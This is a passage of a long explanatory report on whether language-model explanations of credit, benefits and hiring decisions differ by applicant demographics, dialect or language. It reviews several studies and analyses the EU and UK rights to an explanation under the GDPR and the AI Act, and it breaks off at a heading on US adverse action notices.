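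Mayne and colleagues' results deserve more weight than Rastogi's on whether explanations carry any information, because the models were stronger and the tasks were more like credit or eligibility decisions. The two studies don't contradict each other, because an explanation can improve predictions on average even if the particular fact it names played no part in a given decision. This average improvement is more useful to an agency that wants to learn how a model tends to decide than to Ruth, who has one letter and needs to know whether lowering her income will get her the benefit.

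## Do the reasons depend on who the person is?

Random sampling, batching and model updates can change the explanation anyone receives. It would be worse if the reasons changed with a person's name, sex, religion or way of writing, because the same people would then keep getting the poorer explanation. The relevant measure is cross-user agreement, or how often two sessions on the same case give the same grounds when the users differ only in details that should not matter. Most experiments so far have measured wording instead.

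This concern predates explanations written by language models. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined tools that explain a complex scoring model by fitting a simpler model to it, and measured how often the simple model reproduced the complex model's predictions for different groups. A straight line, for example, may follow the complex model closely for one group and badly for another. On data about US law students, the tool LIME reproduced predictions up to 21.4 percentage points less often for the worst-served racial group than for students on average. That was the largest gap, and in several other tests the gap was below one point. Another tool, SHAP, showed no gap when it used every feature, but gaps appeared when it used only some of them, as a letter listing a few main reasons does. The group with the worst explanations was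 not always the minority.

### Four hundred pairs of explanations

In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) tested whether language models justify the same decision equally well for different people. The study used 80 scenarios, 20 each in hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgement. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's demographics, signalled by the name. The prompt stated the outcome, so the model only had to justify it, as it would when writing notices for decisions an official has already made. Five models responded to both versions of every scenario, which gave 400 pairs of explanations.

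Veldanda compared the two explanations in each pair on eight measures. The effect size in the table, Cohen's d, is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps.

| Measure | How Veldanda calculated it | Average gap within a pair | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | 29.9 | 0.46 |
| Distinct points | Groups of sentences with similar meanings | 3.7 | 0.77 |
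| Sentiment | Score from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Hedging | Weighted count of phrases such as "might" and "unclear", divided by length | 0.0096 | 0.81 |
| Reading level | US school grades | 2.0 | 0.86 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Different words as a share of all words | 0.045 | 0.59 |
| Specialist terms | Share of words on a list for the field | 0.011 | 0.77 |
| Link to the decision | How much the text changes when the model justifies the opposite outcome | 0.13 | 0.57 |

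All eight gaps were statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁶²). The average gap in length was 74.0 words for Qwen3 32B, 5.9 times the 12.6 words for Llama 3.3 70B. For some scenarios, Qwen3 wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several detailed paragraphs about the other.

None of the eight measures records which reasons an explanation gave. The number of distinct points comes closest, but two explanations can each make three points and have none in common. Veldanda also left out factual correctness, because checking it would have required experts to label the true grounds.

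### Gaps without a direction

The main test has a more basic problem. Veldanda took the size of the gap in each pair, ignored its direction, and tested whether the typical gap was greater than zero. Any large enough collection of texts that differ at all will pass this test.

Suppose that in five pairs the woman's letter is longer than the man's by 10, −10, 20, −20 and 0 words. On average, neither sex gets the longer letter, but without the minus signs the gaps average 12 words. With 400 of these unsigned gaps, none of them zero, the test gives a p-value of around 10⁻⁶⁷ whatever their sizes. Veldanda reports values of this order for most of the measures.

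The effect sizes have the same defect. In the example, d is 12 ÷ 8.4, or about 1.4, which counts as "large" by the usual convention even though the letters favour neither sex. If every gap were ten times bigger, the average and the standard deviation would both grow tenfold and d would still be 1.4. Random differences that follow a bell curve give a d of about 1.3. Values of 0.46 to 0.86 therefore give little indication of how big the differences are, and they don't show that the demographic details caused them.

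To show that, Veldanda would have needed a baseline, such as pairs in which the name stayed the same. Even at temperature zero, the setting used here, two runs can produce different texts, and changing any word in a prompt can change the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without the paraphrasing result, the 14.9% would look like evidence of gender bias.

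Some biases remain even after comparison with a baseline. Yang and colleagues also had two models judge from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female shifted the models' scores towards "nurse" by more than a paraphrase did. The shift was consistent but so small that it rarely changed the answer. The gaps Veldanda found could include a similar effect.

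The 5.9-fold difference between models is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a model whose texts vary more will show larger gaps between any two prompts. The set-up may also explain part of the difference. Veldanda limited each answer to 512 tokens and removed Qwen3's written-out thinking before measuring the explanation. If the thinking used up most of the limit, almost no explanation would be left, which could account for the answers of fewer than ten words.

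Veldanda also tried two instructions on Qwen3 and GPT-OSS 120B, the models with the largest gaps. The first was to ignore personal characteristics and reason only from objective facts. The second was to give equally detailed and respectful explanations whatever the person's background. Neither significantly reduced the gaps in length, sentiment, hedging, reading level, vocabulary or specialist terms. Under the first instruction, Qwen3's average gap in length rose from 74.0 to 101.1 words, although this increase was not significant.

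There were two exceptions. The gap in the number of distinct points fell from about 4.2 to 3.2 in GPT-OSS. The gap in how closely the text depended on the decision fell by 78% to 95% in both models. Veldanda warns, however, that this second change could simply mean all the explanations had become equally generic.

Veldanda hypothesizes that models acquire the stylistic inequalities in training, so only further training can remove them. That may be right, but the results also fit a simpler explanation. Most of the gaps may have been ordinary variation between texts, in which case an instruction about fairness would have had nothing to correct.

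### Who got the longer explanation?

Veldanda's better evidence comes from a smaller analysis that kept the direction of each difference. A positive number in this table means the first group scored higher, and an asterisk marks p below 0.05.

| Comparison | Pairs | Words | Distinct points | Reading level (grades) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* | −0.46 |
| Racial minorities and White people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 | −0.14 |
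| Older and younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 | −0.02 |
| Muslims and Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* | +0.58* |
| People in two or more minority groups and others | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 | +0.26 |

Women received longer explanations with more distinct points, while Muslim applicants received fewer points in harder language. No differences by race or age were significant. Veldanda also tested sentiment and specialist terms the same way and found no significant differences. In total, 4 of 25 results were significant before any correction for the number of tests.

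Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 25 tests. There were four, but the two for women are closely related, because a longer explanation usually has room for more points. The pairs are also not independent. The 40 pairs on religion come from only 8 scenarios, each given to five models, so one oddly worded scenario could affect five pairs. The p-value for the missing points in Muslim applicants' explanations was 0.032, which would not be significant after correcting for 25 tests.

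The significance test counted the pairs in which the woman's explanation was longer, which was 60% of them, and ignored the size of each difference. It supports the claim that women's explanations were more often longer, but not the average difference of 17.3 words, which a few extreme answers from Qwen3 could have raised considerably. These results justify a larger study, particularly on religion, but they do not establish a bias.

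An earlier study has similar weaknesses. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, gave GPT-4 and a Llama model 30 requests for career advice, each in eight versions that stated different user identities. GPT-4 hedged more when advising younger men than when advising older US-born women. But the researchers ran each prompt once, and for each model and measure they reported the largest of 28 differences without correcting for the number of comparisons. They describe the findings as exploratory.

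### The person's label and the person's facts

A stronger design gives the language model known reasons for a decision and checks how it reports them. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained scoring models on four public datasets covering credit, employment, school and law school admission. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavourable decision and used SHAP to find the three features that had affected the score most. Five language models then wrote explanations for these people. The researchers could therefore check whether each explanation named the right features, gave their correct values and correctly said whether each had counted for or against the person.

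The researchers had a language model write each explanation with the person's protected characteristics (such as sex, race or age) shown, hidden or swapped for another group's. The scoring models never used these characteristics. If swapping the characteristics changed the text, the language model was reacting to them, while any difference between groups that remained when they were hidden came from other facts in people's files. The researchers ran each prompt only once, but they tested for differences in a consistent direction and corrected for multiple tests, so random variation is much less likely to explain their findings than to explain Veldanda's main result.

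Depending on the model, the explanations mentioned between 94% and almost 100% of the three most important features. The groups differed more in whether the statements about those features were true, and in what the model added.

The facts in people's files led to most of the false statements. In a dataset of Saudi employees, having one to five years' experience counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o mini told 37 of 39 such employees that it had counted against them, apparently because more experience sounds better. About 53% of the women had one to five years' experience, compared with 26% of the men. Partly as a result, the model correctly stated whether the most important feature had helped or hurt the person for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Age showed the same pattern, and relabelling young employees as older barely changed the model's accuracy.

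A model can apply the same mistaken assumption to everyone and still give one group worse explanations. Hiding people's protected characteristics doesn't solve this, and in one case it made it worse. GPT-4o mini sometimes told employees with outside job offers that they had received few. It did so in 20 of 38 cases when the characteristics were hidden and in 6 when they were shown. The two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, made few errors and showed no significant group differences in accuracy.

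The label itself also affected the explanations, even in the most accurate models. Claude assured 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no role in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, their rate fell to 10%. The assurance was true, but it took up space in a text limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' explanations mentioned 14.7% of the less important features when the model could see their race and 28.0% when it could not. There were only three such features, so the loss was less than half a feature per explanation.

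A more serious effect appeared in the school data, where a personal label changed the reasons GPT-4o mini gave as well as the wording. Labelling a student as being in bad health, with everything else unchanged, raised mentions of health from 2% to 44%. Nearly half of the mentions for students in poor health falsely claimed that health had affected the decision to assign remedial classes, even though the prompt stated that the scoring model had not used it.

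When Claude and GPT-4.1 were not shown the protected characteristics, the researchers found no significant differences between groups. With 100 people per dataset, they could have missed small differences.

Differences in tone are easier to find than differences in the grounds for a decision. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) compares the reasons that five models gave for hiring decisions on matched résumés. The models described women more warmly and men as showing more initiative. Differences by race were inconsistent, and the texts about women were only slightly more positive overall. A rejected applicant might reasonably resent the stereotype, but the wording alone doesn't show whether men and women received different grounds for the decision.

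### How the person writes

Even if an agency deletes the field for race or sex, an applicant's statement may still reveal something about who they are. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) converted exam and logic questions from Standard American English into African American English, keeping the content as close as possible. Seven models answered both versions and explained their answers.

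The explanations were about equally long, but those for the African American English questions used simpler language and more tentative words. GPT-4's explanations scored 48.5 for African American English and 40.5 for Standard American English on a readability scale where higher means easier. For GPT-3.5, the gap nearly doubled, from 5.0 to 9.7 points, when the model justified an answer it had already given instead of reasoning towards one. Post hoc explanations may differ more between dialects, although GPT-4's gap grew only from 5.0 to 5.6.

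Simpler language may help the reader, but the drop in consistency is harder to defend. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 questions ten times each and measured how widely the answers varied, where zero means the answer never changed. GPT-4 scored 0.54 for Standard American English and 0.90 for African American English, and the other six models were also less consistent for African American English. If this carries over to casework, the answers given to people who write in African American English would vary more from run to run than those given to others, even if the model were not systematically biased against them.

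The models were also less accurate on the African American English questions, so some of the explanations were for different answers. Another language model had converted the questions into African American English, and there was no comparison with ordinary paraphrases, so part of the effect may come from the rewording itself. The models date from 2024 or earlier. One result suggests that prompts can even out some aspects of style. A prompt focused on readability cut GPT-4's readability gap from 8.0 to 2.7 points. Veldanda tested two other instructions, one asking for objectivity and the other for equal detail and respect, but they did not significantly narrow the gap in reading level.

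*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* uses people's natural writing instead of converted text. The researchers placed real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people before questions about benefits, law, medicine, pay and politics. Two open models changed their answers with the user's apparent gender or ethnicity in every area, and in some areas on more than half of the questions. The researchers counted a question if the answers shifted by a statistically significant amount, and with about 8,000 conversations even a small shift can be significant. The result therefore doesn't mean that half the users would get a different answer. The researchers recorded only yes/no answers and salary figures, so the experiment shows that the outcome can depend on how people write, but not whether the reasons do.

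For people who write in a language other than English, the language of the explanation matters too. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) translated test questions into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. Two small open models answered each question, quoted words from it as the basis for the answer, and explained the answer either in the same language or in English. The researchers then removed the quoted words to test whether the answer depended on them. On a logic task in Hindi, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 71.9% of the time when it explained itself in Hindi, but 46.1% of the time when it explained itself in English.

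The answers were nearly as accurate in one condition as in the other, so the English explanations pointed to evidence that had mattered less, even though they often matched human explanations better. A caseworker who reads only English might find an English explanation of a decision on a Hindi application convincing and still learn less about what drove the decision. English explanations also did worse on hate speech, where Banerjee and colleagues suggest they lose social cues in the original text. This matters to platforms whose reviewers work in English.

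### Does a poorer explanation make it harder to appeal?

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that giving groups equivalent explanations is not enough if some people are less able to understand and act on them. None of these experiments tested that ability. Veldanda used only automated measures, and Van den Bulck and colleagues leave open whether the differences they found affect how people understand or contest a decision.

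The automated measures cannot show whether differences between explanations harm people, because it is unclear how those differences affect an appeal. Seventeen extra words may give a woman another fact to dispute, or they may make the deadline harder to find. A hedged explanation may encourage someone to appeal because the decision sounds uncertain, or it may leave them unsure what to challenge. A false reason is more clearly harmful. A student who reads that poor health led to the decision may spend weeks getting a doctor's letter, even though the scoring model never used health.

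Two letters can also score the same on length, tone, reading level and number of points but give different reasons. For example, one could tell Ruth only about her income, and the other could tell Omar only about his savings.

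## How does the right to explanation in EU and UK law apply?

In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU law on personal data. The EU's AI Act adds a second right that also covers decisions an official makes with an AI system's help. The UK has its own version of the GDPR but no equivalent of the AI Act. All these rights belong to individuals, so if Ruth and Omar lived in the EU, each might be able to find out why the agency refused them, but neither could insist on getting the same explanation as the other.

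### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. If an organisation relies on legislation instead, that legislation must contain its own suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually rely on legislation, so what Ruth could demand would depend partly on national law.

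Article 15(1)(h) entitles anyone who asks to know whether an organisation makes automated decisions about them, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Articles 13 and 14 use the same wording for what organisations must tell people when obtaining their data. At that stage there is usually no decision to explain yet.

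The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71 of the GDPR, part of the preamble, which isn't binding by itself. For years, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation or only a weaker right to be informed. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes this split and refers to explanations that cover all cases instead of the individual one, a position similar to one taken by Austria's Federal Administrative Court. General explanations would be uniform, but applicants wouldn't learn from them why their own applications had failed.

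### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems to leave out any decision that a human signs. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding* (7 December 2023). A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

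The ruling places the duty to explain on the company that has the information. Without the ruling, the applicant could have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't made the lending decision.

The same reasoning could apply to an official who has five minutes to review a ruling drafted by a language model, as in the Nevada unemployment agency's plan. If the official nearly always signs, the draft is effectively the decision. However, *SCHUFA* concerned a score that one company sold to another, and the court left national courts to judge how strongly a lender relies on a score. An official who reads the file, weighs other evidence and sometimes rejects the draft probably falls outside Article 22.

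### A refusal over €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court explained what a person can demand. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from saying more. It lost in 2019 but still gave CK no further information. She tried to have the ruling enforced, but the city of Vienna found that the company had already told her enough.

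CK challenged this in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert listed four items:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

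The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. She could then have checked the explanation against the results for other people. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much.

The Court first looked at the word "meaningful" in different language versions of the GDPR. The emphasis is on usefulness in Dutch, relevance in Romanian and importance in Spanish. The Court treated these senses as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the information, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. They can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result.

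Under this right, the organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court adds that people must be able to understand which of their data were used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's formula would therefore have failed as an explanation, though it might have helped a specialist to check one.

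The Court also held that the complexity of a system doesn't excuse an organisation from explaining it, so a lender that uses a language model can't escape the duty by saying that nobody understands how the model works. The word "actually" means that a plausible story is not enough. If a lender asks a model to explain its own decision and passes on the answer, the lender risks breaching the duty whenever that answer doesn't reflect how the model reached the decision.

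### What would have changed the result?

The Court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. It is short, reveals no formula, and gives people information they can act on.

It can also give people in the same position different explanations. The earlier credit score falls by 0.2 points for each percentage point of credit utilisation and by 5 points for each late payment. If two applicants each have a utilisation of 60% and 2 late payments, and both miss the cut-off by 5 points, the lender could tell one that they would have passed with one fewer late payment and the other that they would have passed with a utilisation of 35%, since 0.2 × (60 − 35) = 5. Both statements are true, but the first applicant will conclude that they have to wait, while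 the second will start paying down balances.

In Ruth's case, changing only one fact would not have altered the decision, so the agency's letter would have to tell her that both amounts needed to be within the limits. The Court did not deal with either situation. It said only that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible.

### Two scores for one customer

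Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score showing very good credit standing and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. Yet the assessment behind the refusal found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information the company gave her was false.

The Court of Justice said that if the company had not given CK the profile it had produced for the phone operator, she could obtain it through her ordinary right of access to her personal data. She was also entitled to an explanation of why that profile differed from the one the company had shown her. Under the GDPR, the company therefore had to explain how it reached the result that was used, and explaining a different calculation was not enough.

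Post hoc tools such as LIME explain a complex model through a simpler one. If the simpler model would have approved someone whom the complex model refused, explaining the simpler model doesn't explain the refusal. The court didn't discuss this technique, but a lender using it would find it hard to say that it had explained the procedure "actually applied".

### Trade secrets and other people's scores

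Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that considers information secret has to hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, including the list of scores the expert wanted. CK had no automatic right to that list, but an authority or court could examine it and, if necessary, let her see part of it.

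At this point in the case, EU data protection law comes closest to comparing how two people were treated. But the comparison was meant to check whether CK's own explanation was true, and nobody asked whether Dun & Bradstreet had given other customers the same explanation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's right to an explanation is in Article 86, and its full text is available in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The right is against the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI system, such as a bank or an agency. It has three main conditions:

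- The deployer took the decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Annex III covers systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits, but not ordinary content moderation, for which platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act.

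Article 86 omits the word "solely", so an agency owes an explanation if the system's output was part of the basis for a decision, even if an official weighed other evidence, disagreed with the system on some points and wrote the decision personally. This greatly extends the GDPR right, since agencies often keep a human in the process. However, Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a customer refused a loan by a bank's software with no human involved would mainly use the GDPR.

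| How the decision is made | Explanation under GDPR Article 15(1)(h)? | Explanation under AI Act Article 86, once it applies? |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's software refuses a loan by itself | Yes, from the bank | Only where the GDPR right falls short |
| A loan officer draws strongly on a credit bureau's score | Yes, from the bureau | Yes, from the bank |
| A benefits official weighs a system's recommendation with other evidence | Probably not | Yes, from the agency |
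| An official decides alone and a language model writes the letter | No | Probably not |

In the second case, an applicant can receive two explanations for one refusal. The credit bureau explains the score, and the bank explains the main elements of the decision. The bureau might stress late payments while the bank stresses income, and neither law requires them to coordinate. The applicant would have to work out how the two explanations fit together.

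In the last case, which Veldanda tested, the model's output comes after the decision, so the decision can hardly be based on it. A model that only drafts the letter may therefore fall outside both rights, even if the letter gives a false reason. The recipient would have to rely on national rules about official reasons or on other data protection duties, such as keeping personal data accurate.

### When does Article 86 start to apply?

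Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which set the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the obligations of the companies and agencies that supply or use them. For systems listed in Annex III, these sections will now apply from 2 December 2027. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

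Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The Omnibus amendments follow the order of the Act and go from Article 77 to Article 95, so the date for Article 86 is still 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu gives it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1.

One reading is that Article 86 already applies. Annex III is part of the Act, so anyone can check whether it lists credit scoring. The legislators named the sections they wanted to postpone and left this article out. Their reasons for the delay also don't fit the article well, because a bank doesn't need a technical standard to tell a customer why it refused a loan.

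On the other reading, no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. The exceptions in Article 6(3) give this reading some support. They provide that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. If Annex III applied without Article 6, these exceptions would be missing and the right to an explanation would be wider in 2026 than in 2028, which the legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

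Article 111(2) makes the choice between these readings less important. As amended, it covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the date Chapter III applies. The Act applies to operators of these systems, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, treats that date as the new deadline, which for Annex III is 2 December 2027. Any system a bank uses today was in use before then. So even if Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, the wording of Article 111(2) seems to exempt every current deployer from it for now.

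The text of Article 111(2) favours the view that deployers of older systems don't yet owe this explanation, although only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The article refers to "this Regulation" as a whole and makes an exception for Article 5, which bans certain uses of AI, but not for Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation. A court might still conclude that the grace period covers only the product rules and leaves that right intact, because the recital on the grace period is mainly about products and explains that companies can keep selling units of an existing type without new certification.

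The grace period for public authorities ends on 2 August 2030, and they must comply by then however old their systems are. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the same date. Banks have no such final deadline.

| System | When the deployer owes an Article 86 explanation, on the wording of Article 111(2) |
|---|---|
| A bank's scoring model, in use since 2026 and never significantly changed | Possibly never |
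| The same model after a significant redesign in 2028 | From the redesign |
| A scoring model first sold in 2028 | From its first use |
| A benefits agency's system, in use since 2026 and unchanged | By 2 August 2030 |

The grace period depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also notes. A bank that buys a scoring model in 2029 could still benefit from it if the supplier first sold that model in 2027 and hasn't redesigned it. A customer of this bank might therefore have no right under Article 86, while a customer of another bank with identical finances would. The GDPR would protect both customers if the decision were automated.

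It is also unclear when an update becomes a significant change in design. A small recalibration of a credit score probably doesn't count, while replacing the whole model probably does. A provider who wants to keep the grace period has a reason to describe each update as minor.

The European Commission's guidance concentrates on which systems are high-risk. The law firm DAC Beachcroft described draft guidelines on this in August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to issue these guidelines, so they can be published before the rules they interpret take effect. They should help decide whether a tool that only drafts letters is high-risk. In May 2026 the Commission also reviewed the Annex III list and concluded it needed no immediate changes, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

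### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The AI Omnibus is part of a wider simplification of EU digital law. A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would change the GDPR. Its first version, which the Commission published in November 2025, would have turned Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them.

Member states seem to have resisted this. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and said it appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later draft restated in a recital that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions.

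The Council announced its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament can begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position. Until the two institutions agree on a text, Article 22 remains as it was when the Court decided *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

### The UK's new rules

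The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to make most automated decisions. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin.

In return, the organisation must have safeguards for every significant decision it takes without meaningful human involvement. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. This is stronger in one respect than the EU's Article 22, which doesn't expressly list information among its safeguards. People also don't have to request this information, as they do under Article 15(1)(h), which the UK has kept alongside the new rules.

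The UK test of "meaningful human involvement" differs from the EU test of whether a decision was "solely" automated. An organisation applying the UK test has to consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. An official who routinely signs whatever the system proposes probably wouldn't count as meaningfully involved. The UK test could therefore lead to the same result as *SCHUFA*, but the government can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. UK courts may take *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account but don't have to follow them, because the Court of Justice decided both after the UK left the EU.

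In 2020, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance with the Alan Turing Institute that comes close to addressing uniformity. *Explaining decisions made with AI* distinguishes several types of explanation, including a "rationale" explanation, which gives the reasons for a decision, and a "fairness" explanation, which can include how the organisation treated similar people. For example, the guidance suggests showing whether someone with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity would have received the same outcome. This compares outcomes, so it wouldn't reveal that Ruth and Omar had been refused on different stated grounds. The guidance also predates the 2025 Act and creates no legal duty of its own.

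### Must two people's explanations match?

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires an organisation to compare the explanations it gives to different people. But if each explanation is true and complete, many of the differences between them will disappear.

The agency cited only income in Ruth's letter and only savings in Omar's. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Article 15(1)(h) covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles applied. The savings limit is clearly relevant to Ruth, because she can't sensibly decide whether to contest the refusal without knowing about it. If the agency's decision falls under Article 22, both letters are probably inadequate. Once the agency corrects them, each will list both limits, so the two will match. Ruth can make this argument without mentioning Omar, although his letter would be useful evidence that hers is incomplete.

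This works less well for a score built from dozens of features. The explanation must be concise, so the lender has to choose what to include. It could tell one applicant about late payments and another with the same file about how much of their available credit they use, and both explanations might be lawful. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues for reading the right more broadly, to cover any evidence that helps people understand how an organisation decides. Data about similar applicants could count as such evidence, but this goes beyond what the Court has held.

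If a language model relied on income in one session and savings in another, faithful explanations of the two decisions would have to differ. Forcing the letters that explain them to match would make at least one letter false. The defect would be in how the agency makes its decisions, and a right to an explanation can only reveal it.

Equality law does compare people, but only where a protected characteristic such as sex, race, religion or disability is involved. The UK's Equality Act 2010 covers both services and public functions, so a letter explaining a decision could plausibly count as part of how an organisation treats someone. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. If a school's letters to disabled students falsely blamed their health for a decision, as GPT-4o mini sometimes did in the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, the students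 would have a serious complaint.

Indirect discrimination arises when a practice applies to everyone but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation can't justify it. The model's mistake about work experience in the same study fits this description, because it was the same for both sexes but led to false explanations more often for women. Neither kind of claim would help two people whose letters differ because of random sampling, unless the differences also correlated with a protected characteristic.

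A person who has only their own letter will find it difficult to prove such a pattern. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else. However, a national court could consider the employer's refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

Organisations and public bodies are better placed to look for patterns. The European Parliament and Council extended the conditions under which organisations may process sensitive data to detect bias, and these conditions now cover deployers of high-risk systems. An agency could use this to check whether people of different ethnic origins receive equally accurate explanations. Equality bodies can also request documents created under the AI Act through the authorities that supervise AI systems, although many of those documents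 won't exist until the postponed duties apply.

In public law, the duty of good administration includes a duty to give reasons. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights sets this out for the EU's own institutions, and a similar general principle applies to member states when they act within EU law. The Court of Justice has long held that brief reasons can be enough for a decision that follows settled practice, while one that goes appreciably further than earlier decisions needs a fuller account. This comes closer to a duty of consistency, because the authority has to know its earlier decisions and explain any departure from them. But it concerns changes in what the authority decides, so an agency that refuses both Ruth and Omar under the same two limits hasn't departed from its practice, even though it has described that practice in two ways.

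English law offers less, as it has no general duty to give reasons, though fairness or legislation often requires them. In *Gallaher* (2018), the UK Supreme Court considered a dispute over penalties paid by companies that had settled with the competition regulator. The regulator had given one company an assurance about what would happen if others appealed successfully, and later repaid its penalty. Other companies that had received no assurance wanted the same treatment. The Court held that unequal treatment by a public body is not a separate ground of challenge and is unlawful only on ordinary grounds, such as irrationality.

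Ruth might still win on that ground, since an agency would struggle to rationally justify choosing at random which limit to mention. Her case would be stronger if the agency had published a policy of listing every limit an applicant exceeds. UK public bodies must follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to, so Ruth and Omar could each insist on the full list.

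## What do US rules for credit and public benefits require?

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit owes them a notice under federal credit law, and an agency that cuts someone's benefits owes them one under the Constitution and the programme's rules. There is no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. These duties are decades older than language models and apply whatever technology makes the decision. None of them requires two people's reasons to match, and the credit rules expressly allow methods that can give the same applicant different reasons.

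### The adverse action notice

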